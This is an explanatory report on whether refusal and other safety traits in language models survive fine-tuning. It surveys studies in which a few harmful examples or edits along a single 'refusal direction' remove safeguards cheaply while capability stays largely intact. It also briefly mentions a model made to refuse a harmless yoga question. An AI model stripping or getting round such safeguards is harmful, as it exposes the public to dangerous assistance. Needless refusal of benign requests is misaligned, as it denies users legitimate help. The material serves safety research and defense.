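# Which links between safety and capability in AI models survive further fine-tuning

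## What a coupling between safety and capability is, and how fine-tuning tests it

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. What it writes depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developers set by training it on examples. Most publicly released models combine capability with some degree of safety. They write software, explain chemistry and do well in exams, and they refuse many requests for help with serious harm. A coupling is a link between a safety behavior and a capability, such that a model with one tends to have the other. Whether the link holds matters most after release, when other people can train the model further and may not want the safety behavior.

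### Where the two traits come from

Developers train a model in phases. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights after each error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet act as an assistant.

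Post-training covers the shorter phases that follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies, and a scoring system rewards some and penalizes others. Developers do most of their safety work at this stage, and the most visible result is refusal, where the model declines a request that it classifies as harmful. Refusal is a propensity, meaning something the model tends to do, as distinct from its knowledge or abilities. Researchers usually measure it by the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Many papers instead report an "attack success rate", often with trick prompts among the requests. A lower rate is safer on both measures.

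From here on, fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Benign fine-tuning is not aimed at the safeguards, as when a hospital trains the model on its own notes or a law firm on its contracts. Harmful fine-tuning uses data meant to remove them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for open models, distinguishes the two by the intent of the person doing the training, and stresses that a developer who only wants better results on a harmless task can still weaken the safeguards by accident.

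Neither sort of fine-tuning has to alter the original weights. Each layer stores its weights in a large grid of numbers, a matrix *W*. A low-rank adapter freezes *W*, trains two thin matrices *A* and *B*, and adds their product, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training that changes only the adapter. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices with an inner width of 8 hold 65,536 in total, about 0.4 percent as many. An adapter of this size can still change the behavior of the whole model.

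Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds its weights. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter its inputs and outputs, monitor how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it has none of these controls over a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, which the company has no reliable way to withdraw. Users can also switch off any filter that ships with the model. Any remaining safety has to be in the weights, which users can also retrain.

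### Shared mechanism and co-occurrence

Suppose a survey of released models finds that those that refuse most reliably also score highest in chemistry. One explanation is a shared mechanism, in which the same part of the network produces both traits, so changing one changes the other. The other is co-occurrence, in which nothing inside the network links the traits, and they may appear together only because the same well-funded developers trained both into their models. Geneticists face a similar ambiguity when two traits occur together in a population, since a single gene may affect both or two neighboring genes may be inherited together. Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, note that the reshuffling of genes between generations can separate neighboring genes but cannot separate a single gene from its effects.

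We have reason to expect that safety and capability share some machinery in language models. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe replies and useful ones both require the model to understand what the user wants, apply relevant knowledge and think through the consequences. In the paper's example, a user asks for help recovering an online account. The knowledge of authentication that makes the help useful also lets the model notice when the steps would hand the account to an intruder.

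That argument gives better reason to think that refusal depends on understanding than the reverse. A model has to understand that a request is harmful before it can refuse it for that reason, so damage to understanding should damage refusal, but it does not follow that the model needs refusal in order to understand. Li and colleagues found that the weights that matter most for safe replies overlap with those that matter for ordinary tasks. The same overlap could occur in a model that uses its general knowledge to recognize danger and a much smaller mechanism to refuse, and further training could remove that mechanism without removing the knowledge.

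Surveys of finished models cannot show whether one trait depends on the other, because every model surveyed has both. Fine-tuning can help because an experimenter can use it to change one trait and then measure the other. If refusals disappear and the model's chemistry score stays the same, the score did not depend on whatever produced the refusals. If both fall, they may share a mechanism, but rough training can also damage many unrelated abilities at once. Li and colleagues apply the same idea in their criteria for a true "safety region" in a network, where changes to the region should alter safety without affecting other abilities.

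### Persistence, separability and return

Further training of a model that has a safety trait raises three questions. The first is persistence, which is whether the trait survives fine-tuning aimed at something else. The second is separability, which is whether someone can deliberately remove the trait without reducing the model's capability. The third is return, which is whether a trait that training seemed to remove comes back after more training or under particular prompts.

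An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Two models, A and B, each receive 100 harmful requests and take an exam marked out of 100.

| | A: refusals | A: exam score | B: refusals | B: exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 98 | 70 | 98 | 70 |
| After a million ordinary examples | 96 | 71 | 96 | 71 |
| After fifty chosen examples instead | 4 | 70 | 4 | 31 |

Refusal persists in both models. In A it is also fully separable, since fifty examples remove it without changing the exam score. The same fine-tuning makes B compliant too, but cuts its score by more than half. This difference did not show up in the figures at release or after fine-tuning on the million ordinary examples.

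Fifty examples can do what a million could not because training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces error on the data at hand. Recipes and tax questions contain nothing the model ought to refuse, so they put little direct pressure on refusal, though harmless data do sometimes wear refusals down. The fifty chosen examples all push against it. The readiness to comply can also return after safety retraining. Suppose A's developer trains the refusals back in, to 97 out of 100, and a few hundred harmless recipes then bring them down to 40. The retraining had then only hidden the readiness to comply, not removed it.

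Real experiments often answer just one of these questions. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) includes a clean test of persistence. The researchers trained a model to lack hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry, then fine-tuned it on economics to check whether it could still learn the subject and whether the hazardous knowledge remained absent. They concluded that the model could still be fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. Other tests covered deliberate removal of the safeguard, which did less well in them than first reported. According to Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, later testers overturned the original conclusions by changing details such as the random seed or the prompt format.

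In a more recent case, Zhao and colleagues gave base models a mid-training phase between pretraining and post-training, in which safety problems and general problems followed the same template of goals, knowledge and consequences. They then fine-tuned a model of four billion parameters in two ways. Harmful requests succeeded 5.5 percent of the time after fine-tuning on an equal mix of safety and general examples, and 7.6 percent after fine-tuning on general examples alone. A model without mid-training started from a worse level but slipped by a similar amount, from 10.8 to 13.6 percent, which makes this comparison less striking on its own. Reinforcement learning gave a wider gap. When the researchers removed all safety data and safety rewards from that stage, the ordinary model's safety score dropped by 13.2 points and the mid-trained model's by 1.4.

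In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that leaving any part of the template out of the training data lowered both safety and general ability. A shared mechanism would produce this pattern, but so would poorer data. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning tests used general data and were not meant to undo anything, so they are evidence of persistence but do not show whether safety and general ability can be separated.

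An experimenter testing separability has to measure capability as carefully as safety. Hossain and colleagues count a safeguard as removed only if the model complies more and also keeps most of its general ability. They allow a relative loss of no more than 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model that began at 60 would have to score at least 54 after training. The limit matters because some models looked very harmful when judged by compliance alone, but training had damaged them too much for them to give much practical help.

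There is a general reason to expect suppressed abilities to return. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), argued that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities themselves in place. A little relevant training then revives abilities that seemed to be gone. The same may be true of some kinds of misconduct, which can reappear after retraining that seemed to remove them.

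### Depth as a matter of degree

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make removal burdensome. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much deliberate modification it withstands. People in the field often call safeguards "deep" or "superficial", and on this view the difference is one of degree. A deeper safeguard takes more resources to remove, and those resources can be of several kinds.

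The most common measure of how much fine-tuning a model has undergone is the training step, a single update of the weights from one batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has repeatedly undone safety training and attempts to erase knowledge after pretraining within dozens of steps. Developers of specialized defenses often report that they withstand thousands of steps, but in independent tests the best have lasted several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text on hazardous biology from the training data before pretraining, and the resulting models resisted retraining on that subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

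The same achievement looks smaller by other measures. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had trained on 550 billion tokens, so 300 million is about one part in 1,800 of their original training. In money, the barrier may be lower still. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps can take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they say it is unclear how much the need for suitable data would hinder anyone. Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's capability, and the measured depth depends on how much loss the tester allows. When Hossain and colleagues raised their limit on this loss from 10 to 20 percent, they found more harmful models.

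The number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to recover a capability is, by itself, weak evidence about what the model contains. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the same network can be written in many ways. The number 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, but adding 1 to the first factor gives 16 in one case and 18 in the other. Two versions of a network can likewise give identical answers but respond to training at different speeds. When the researchers changed only how the weights of the models from *Deep Ignorance* were written, the filtered model's advantage shrank or even reversed. Their runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so they do not show what would happen over 10,000.

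Survival is even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. A trait can outlast a round of fine-tuning because the data was unrelated to it, because the training was too short or too mild, or because a defense blocked that method. Casper and colleagues note that safeguards that hold against one kind of modification can fail against another. Removing a trait once, with little effort and no loss of capability, is enough to show that it is separable, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out that a different method would work. Zloczower and colleagues applied six published defenses to four open models and varied only the length of harmful fine-tuning, continuing it for longer than such tests usually run. In all 72 runs the model ended more harmful than it was at release, although in several of them harmfulness rose only as general capability fell.

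## Refusals removed by a few harmful examples

In October 2023, three research groups reported that a small amount of harmful fine-tuning could remove most refusals from well-known chat models. Each group also tested the models' capabilities and found little or no loss on most measures. Those models are now old, but newer open-weight models have the same weakness. Broader tests have since shown that some ways of removing refusals badly damage a model's capabilities, while others hardly affect them.

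### The experiments of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through a paid OpenAI service, and the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. The researchers then tested each model on 330 different harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as compliance only if it scored 5, which meant it fully carried out the request.

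GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 1.8 percent of the requests before fine-tuning and 88.8 percent after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Llama 2's compliance rose from 0.3 percent to 50.0 percent with ten examples and 80.3 percent with fifty. The ten-example run on Llama 2 took only five training steps, although developers use thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe. The capability tests covered only GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its score on MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates a model's conversation out of 10, fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

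A company that controls the fine-tuning can limit this kind of damage. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 23.0 percent of the requests instead of 91.8 percent. That is still far above its rate before fine-tuning, and nobody can make the user of a downloaded model add the refusals.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, tested whether the weakness was limited to one or two developers' models. They trained eight open models from five organizations, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful examples. The training took about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). The models complied with between 0 and 25.5 percent of harmful requests before this training, and all eight complied with at least 98 percent afterwards. Their average scores on six tests of capabilities such as mathematics, reasoning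 and reading changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points.

The 200 test questions came from three categories of harm that did not appear in the training data, so the models were not repeating memorized answers. One Llama 2 model fine-tuned only on English examples also complied with 98.5 percent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French. It seems that fine-tuning reduced the models' general readiness to refuse, and that the knowledge in their answers was already there.

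Larger models were no harder to change. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used low-rank adapters to fine-tune versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They needed one GPU and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. On their own test of 783 harmful requests, the largest model refused 744 at release and five after fine-tuning. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 62 to 63 percent, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose from 82 to 83 percent. They withheld the training data, the exact method and the altered model because of the risk of misuse.

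The compliance figures from the three groups are not strictly comparable. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, so a useless reply to a harmful request would count the same as a useful one, whereas Qi and colleagues required a full answer. The capability results still point in the same direction, and suggest that refusal and capability merely occur together in these models.

### The safety gap

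Three years of work on defenses has not fixed this weakness in open models. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, five of them with published defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to compliant, specific and convincing answers. For every model, at least one method pushed the score above 0.74 while keeping the drop in MMLU-Pro performance within the study's 10 percent limit.

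A high score of this kind shows that a model will answer, but a very small model may answer everything and know little. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two considerations in one number:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The testers measure accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge relevant to weapons but are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. If a model leans toward refusing, the testers take whichever of the four options it gives the highest probability. They measure the compliance rate with a separate set of openly dangerous questions, 283 of them on biological weapons. The safety gap is a model's effective dangerous capability after someone removes its safeguards,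 minus that capability at release.

The smallest Llama 3 model in the study, with one billion parameters, answered 57 percent of the biology questions correctly and complied with 2 percent of the dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability was 0.57 × 0.02, or about 0.01. Dombrowski and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 51 harmful examples. Accuracy stayed at 57 percent and compliance rose to 58 percent, which raised effective dangerous capability to 0.57 × 0.58, or 0.33, a gap of 0.32. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, accuracy stayed at 85 percent and compliance rose from 3 to 80 percent, a gap of 0.65.

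| Llama 3 model (parameters) | Accuracy, before / after | Compliance, before / after | Effective dangerous capability, before / after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.70 | 0.02 / 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.1) | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.66 | 0.34 |
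| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap is wider for the largest model partly because it contains more knowledge, which fine-tuning leaves intact, so the answers it no longer refuses to give are more likely to be right. Its accuracy is about 1.5 times the smallest model's and its compliance rose about 1.4 times as much, which together make the gap roughly twice as wide. Both models score close to zero while the refusals are in place, so the difference is hidden until they are removed. This is one reason to test a model in its worst case before releasing it.

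The gap does not grow steadily, however. Both 70-billion-parameter models have a smaller gap than the 8-billion one because they already answered many of the dangerous questions at release. A small gap can therefore mean there was little safety to remove. Qwen 2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows this more clearly. Its smallest version complied with 74 percent of the biology requests at release. The 51 harmful examples lowered both compliance, to 51 percent, and accuracy, which makes the gap negative. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release would learn more from the level after removal than from the gap. In the Llama models, that level rises from 0.33 in the smallest to 0.68 in the largest.

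The formula is only a rough guide to real danger. Multiplying the two figures assumes that a model is as reliable on the dangerous requests it answers as on harmless multiple-choice questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that this may overstate the risk. The formula also gives credit for guessing, since a model that knew nothing and answered every question would still score 0.25 with four options. If we rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, the gap is 0.24 for the smallest Llama model and 0.62 for the largest, which makes the effect of size even larger than in the published figures.

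### What else changes when refusals go

The strength of the evidence that capability survives depends on what the tests measured. Lermen and colleagues relied on two multiple-choice tests, and a model can keep doing well on those while getting worse at writing its own answers. Yang and colleagues used more varied tests. They also had GPT-4 compare the models' replies to ordinary instructions and saw no obvious difference. But their averages hide larger gains and losses on individual tests. One of the eight models gained 7.9 points on a reasoning test and lost 6.3 on a test of everyday physical knowledge.

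Qi and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on legal tasks. After training on 100 harmful examples, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about causation fell from 70.9 to 59.8 percent, while its success at supplying a citation unaided rose from 3.8 to 7.5 percent. The loss of capability also depended on the training data. A different set of ten examples, none of them openly harmful, raised compliance to 87.3 percent but reduced the MT-Bench score from 8.00 to 6.62.

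Dombrowski and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning lowered the quality of models' written answers, a loss that did not show up on their multiple-choice test. They asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model rate the answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's quality score fell from 0.93 to 0.70, while its accuracy on the biology test did not change. The largest model's quality score fell by only 0.05.

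They also tried editing the weights directly, without any training, to suppress an internal signal associated with refusal, which the next section explains. This made the same 8-billion-parameter model comply with 98 percent of the dangerous biology requests and lowered its quality score by only one point. The damage from fine-tuning therefore came from the training itself rather than from the loss of refusals.

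*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared the two approaches in more detail on six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Three were ordinary chat models and three were trained to reason at length before answering. Each approach removed more refusals than the other on three of the six models. The approaches differed much more in their other effects on the models, as the results for one chat model show.

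| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (percent) | At release | After harmful fine-tuning | After weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 |
| MMLU score | 68.3 | 58.1 | 68.2 |
| Success at following precise instructions | 79.9 | 30.9 | 80.3 |
| Summaries containing unsupported facts | 54.7 | 96.7 | 43.3 |

Across all six models and seven tests of general ability, fine-tuning reduced performance by an average of 13.4 percent and weight editing by 2.2 percent. To measure invented facts, Halloran had the models summarize city council meetings and counted the summaries that were inconsistent with the transcript. Fine-tuning raised the share of inconsistent summaries by an average of 41.2 percentage points, while weight editing lowered it by 1.7. On questions that invite a common misconception, the error rate rose by 8.9 points after fine-tuning and 3.6 after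 editing.

A model can refuse less after fine-tuning and still be less dangerous than before, because a model that invents facts and ignores instructions is a poor assistant for someone with harmful aims. Halloran tested this by having each altered model try to persuade another model to break its safety rules. Weight editing raised the success rate in all twelve comparisons, while fine-tuning lowered it in six. One reasoning model succeeded 64.6 percent of the time at release, 35.2 percent after fine-tuning and 70.4 percent after editing.

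A test of help with cyberattacks had less clear results, partly because some models could hardly get worse. At release, the Llama model in the table refused 98.4 percent of one set of harmful requests but already gave useful help with 98.1 percent of the cyberattack requests. A model's refusal rate evidently depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses.

Halloran's figures for fine-tuning probably overstate how much capability a determined person would have to lose to remove refusals. The training imitated someone hiding harmful examples from a company's filters, so 98 percent of the data was ordinary, harmless text. That text, or the intensity of the training, may have caused much of the loss. Yang and colleagues trained on harmful examples alone and saw almost no change in MMLU scores, though in older models. Weight editing reduced general ability by more than 5 percent in two of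 the reasoning models, and in one of them it only lowered refusals from 81.2 to 70.6 percent.

Hossain and colleagues tested how well MMLU-Pro scores stand in for scores on instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding. When tampering cut the MMLU-Pro score by 10 percent or more, each of the other scores fell by as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. A drop in MMLU-Pro therefore usually indicates wider damage. But the claim that capability survives depends on a steady score meaning no damage elsewhere, and this comparison does not establish that it does. The trivia results give reason to doubt it, because quality fell while multiple-choice accuracy held.

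None of these benchmarks shows whether an altered model could guide someone through a long and dangerous project. Qi and colleagues said in 2023 that only experts in each field could judge how realistic and practical the harmful answers were, and left that for later work. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no public benchmark that pairs realistic high-risk requests with expert answers, and warn that publishing one could be a security risk.

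### Refusal and other safety traits

Despite these gaps in the testing, there is strong evidence that refusal can be separated from the capabilities tested. Researchers have removed refusals many times, at low cost and in models from several developers, with little or no measured loss of capability. Where fine-tuning did reduce quality, weight editing often removed the same refusals from the same model and left quality almost unchanged.

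Even if refusals can be removed separately from capabilities, they can come back. Halloran fine-tuned the models with edited weights on 243,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. Refusals returned to some degree in every model, and one reasoning model ended up refusing far more often than it had at release. The models also became worse at attacking other models, by an average of 37.5 or 45.3 percent (Halloran gives both figures). Help with cyberattacks fell in only half of the models. Either the editing had left much of what refusal depends on intact, or the new data taught it again. In both cases, restoring refusals depends on someone other than the person who removed them, since that person won't want them back.

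The experiments also do not show whether a model that has stopped refusing still recognizes harm. It may well do so if recognition depends on general understanding, as the previous section suggested. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that after harmless fine-tuning, a simple readout of a model's internal state can still detect harmful requests even as refusals weaken.

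Other safety traits may behave differently. Refusal is a propensity, and the models in these experiments already had the knowledge they needed to comply, which fifty-one examples could hardly have taught them. In the formula for effective dangerous capability, refusal training lowers only the compliance rate, and harmful fine-tuning raises it again. A developer who kept the knowledge out of the model would lower the accuracy instead. If the largest Llama model could only guess at the biology questions, with compliance at 80 percent, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25 × 0.80, or 0.20, instead of 0.68, and all of it would come from lucky guesses.

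## Where refusal sits inside a model

If fifty harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals without changing its exam scores, the training that produced the refusals probably changed little of the model. Researchers tested this idea in small, purpose-built models, then looked for where refusal happens in released models. Several groups found that refusal depends on very little of the model, while another found no part of the weights that is used only for safety.

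### A wrapper over existing abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning deletes an ability that a model acquired in pretraining, strengthens a different one, or leaves the ability intact under a thin wrapper. Nobody knows exactly what abilities a released model has, so they used small models whose abilities they had chosen. They wrote the ability directly into the weights of some models and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

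In the main task, a model learned during pretraining to count how often a given letter occurred in a string. Fine-tuning then taught it to count only the letter *b*. In some versions, the researchers used fine-tuning strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. Let *f*(*x*) be the number of times *a* occurs in the string *x*. The wrapper *g* adds one, and the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) + 1.

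Models that had hardly practiced counting *b* in pretraining took this shortcut. They did well when the pattern held and badly otherwise. They also seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*, but a simple readout of their internal states could usually still recover the number. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the old behavior back.

A little more training on the original task also restored the ability to count *a*. Models with plenty of earlier training on *b* could count *a* well again within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had never learned to count *a* needed 4,500 steps.

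Jain and colleagues repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The fairest comparison is between a fine-tuned model and a control that had seen no twists in pretraining, because both wrote twists in 12 percent of their stories before this last round of training.

| Steps of training on twists | Stories with a twist, fine-tuned model | Stories with a twist, control |
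|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The fine-tuned model was well ahead after 30 steps, which suggests that it still had most of what it needed to write twists. These are toy models, and counting letters is very different from explaining chemistry. But if safety training works the same way in a large model, refusal is the wrapper. The model would keep the ability to answer and gain a rule about when to use it, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples would remove the rule.

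### The first few words of a reply

In chat models, much of that rule seems to act on the opening of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models they came from. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The researchers took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written out, and measured how far the two models' predictions differed at every token of the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

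*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

Here *p*(*x*) is the chat model's probability for the token *x*, *q*(*x*) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the two models give every token the same probability, *D* is zero. Suppose there are only two possible openings, and the refusing one has a probability of 10 percent in the base model and 95 percent in the chat model. *D* is then about 2.0. If the probabilities at a later token are 50 and 55 percent, *D* is only about 0.005.

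In both model families tested, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mostly changed how a reply begins. The Llama 2 chat model opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful requests. Later training can easily overwrite fixed phrases like these, even by accident.

A base model with no safety training looks nearly as safe as a safety-trained model if its reply starts with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers made its replies start with a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase they used. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. Text that begins by refusing a request rarely goes on to fulfill it, and a model can learn that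 pattern from pretraining alone.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so changing the opening can be enough to suppress it. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and, once started, finishes it with probability 0.8, so the answer appears 72 percent of the time. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001, the answer almost disappears, even though the second is still 0.8. Ordinary safety training provides little signal for changing the second probability. Human-written example replies do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the later text that a scoring system could penalize.

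This helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so fast. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps and 87.9 percent after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. In another test, they penalized changes to its predictions for the first five tokens much more heavily than later changes, and the same kind of fine-tuning produced harmful answers only 4.6 percent of the time. Like adding refusals to the training data, the penalty protects only models whose developer controls the fine-tuning.

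Safety training can reach further into a reply. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued it 42.1 percent of the time, and the retrained model 2.8 percent. The model's general usefulness hardly changed. More recently, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reported that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, with most of the benefit lasting well beyond the opening. But refusals that reach deep into a reply can still be easy to train away. Harmful fine-tuning still overcame the safety training in Qi and colleagues' retrained model, though in several cases less completely.

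### One direction in the internal state

A model's opening words depend on a list of numbers that it keeps for each token. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the list has 4,096 entries. A direction is a fixed way of weighting those entries to give a single score, much as "north" picks out one component of a position on a map.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". In the smallest Llama 2 model, the direction would be one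 dimension out of 4,096.

The weight editing in the studies by Dombrowski and Halloran builds on this result, and it may have done so little damage because the change was small. In the largest model from each of the five families that Arditi and colleagues tested, MMLU scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points and school mathematics scores by between −0.7 and +1.5. Only accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss, so some of the drop may come from the missing refusals.

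Later work has shown that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and replies that a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each had its own direction, but they shared a common core, and erasing a direction left other components of refusal in place. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. So one direction is often enough to switch refusal off, even though the model also represents refusal elsewhere.

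Arditi and colleagues were also unsure what their direction represents. They named it after its effect, and said it might instead represent "harm" or "danger". Erasing a direction that represents harm would leave the model unable to detect danger, but if the direction represents only the decision to refuse, the model could still detect danger and answer anyway.

### Weights that matter only to safety

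Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for refusal in the weights of two Llama 2 chat models. They scored every weight for its importance to safe replies and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. They first removed the weights that mattered most to safety. The smaller model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tests also fell from 58 percent to about 35 percent, so many of those weights evidently supported general abilities too.

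The researchers then removed only the weights that mattered to safety but not to ordinary tasks, which were less than 3 percent of the total. Without them, the model complied with more than 90 percent of harmful requests, while its average accuracy stayed above 50 percent. The same was true of ranks, the simple components that add up to a weight matrix. Fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, about 2.5 percent, mattered to safety but not to usefulness.

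This suggests freezing the safety weights so that fine-tuning cannot change them. Wei and colleagues tried this defense, and it mostly failed. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the model complied with 94 percent of harmful requests when no weights were frozen and 89 percent when two-thirds of all its weights were frozen. Freezing helped only when the fine-tuning used ten examples. Fine-tuning seems to have bypassed the old refusal mechanism by forming a new route through the unfrozen weights, so a developer cannot work out which weights to protect from knowing where refusal sits in a finished model.

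### The dispute over safety subspaces

Some defenses rest on the stronger assumption that safety has its own region in the weights, which developers could protect while the rest of the model learns. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. To find a candidate safety subspace, they subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, leaving everything post-training changed, and ranked the directions of that change by size.

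They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or harmful examples. If the leading directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should have acted along them more than mathematics fine-tuning did. Both acted along them about equally. Keeping only the part of the fine-tuning that lay along these directions gave more mathematical ability, and more harmfulness, than keeping only the part along the same number of random directions.

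In the Llama 2 model, the leading directions seem to have mattered more for harm than for mathematics, a difference that the paper's broad conclusion leaves out. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and full harmful fine-tuning raised the score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping the leading half of the directions gave 2.61, and keeping a random half gave 2.09. In mathematics, the leading half gave 26 percent and a random half gave 25 percent, up from 20 percent.

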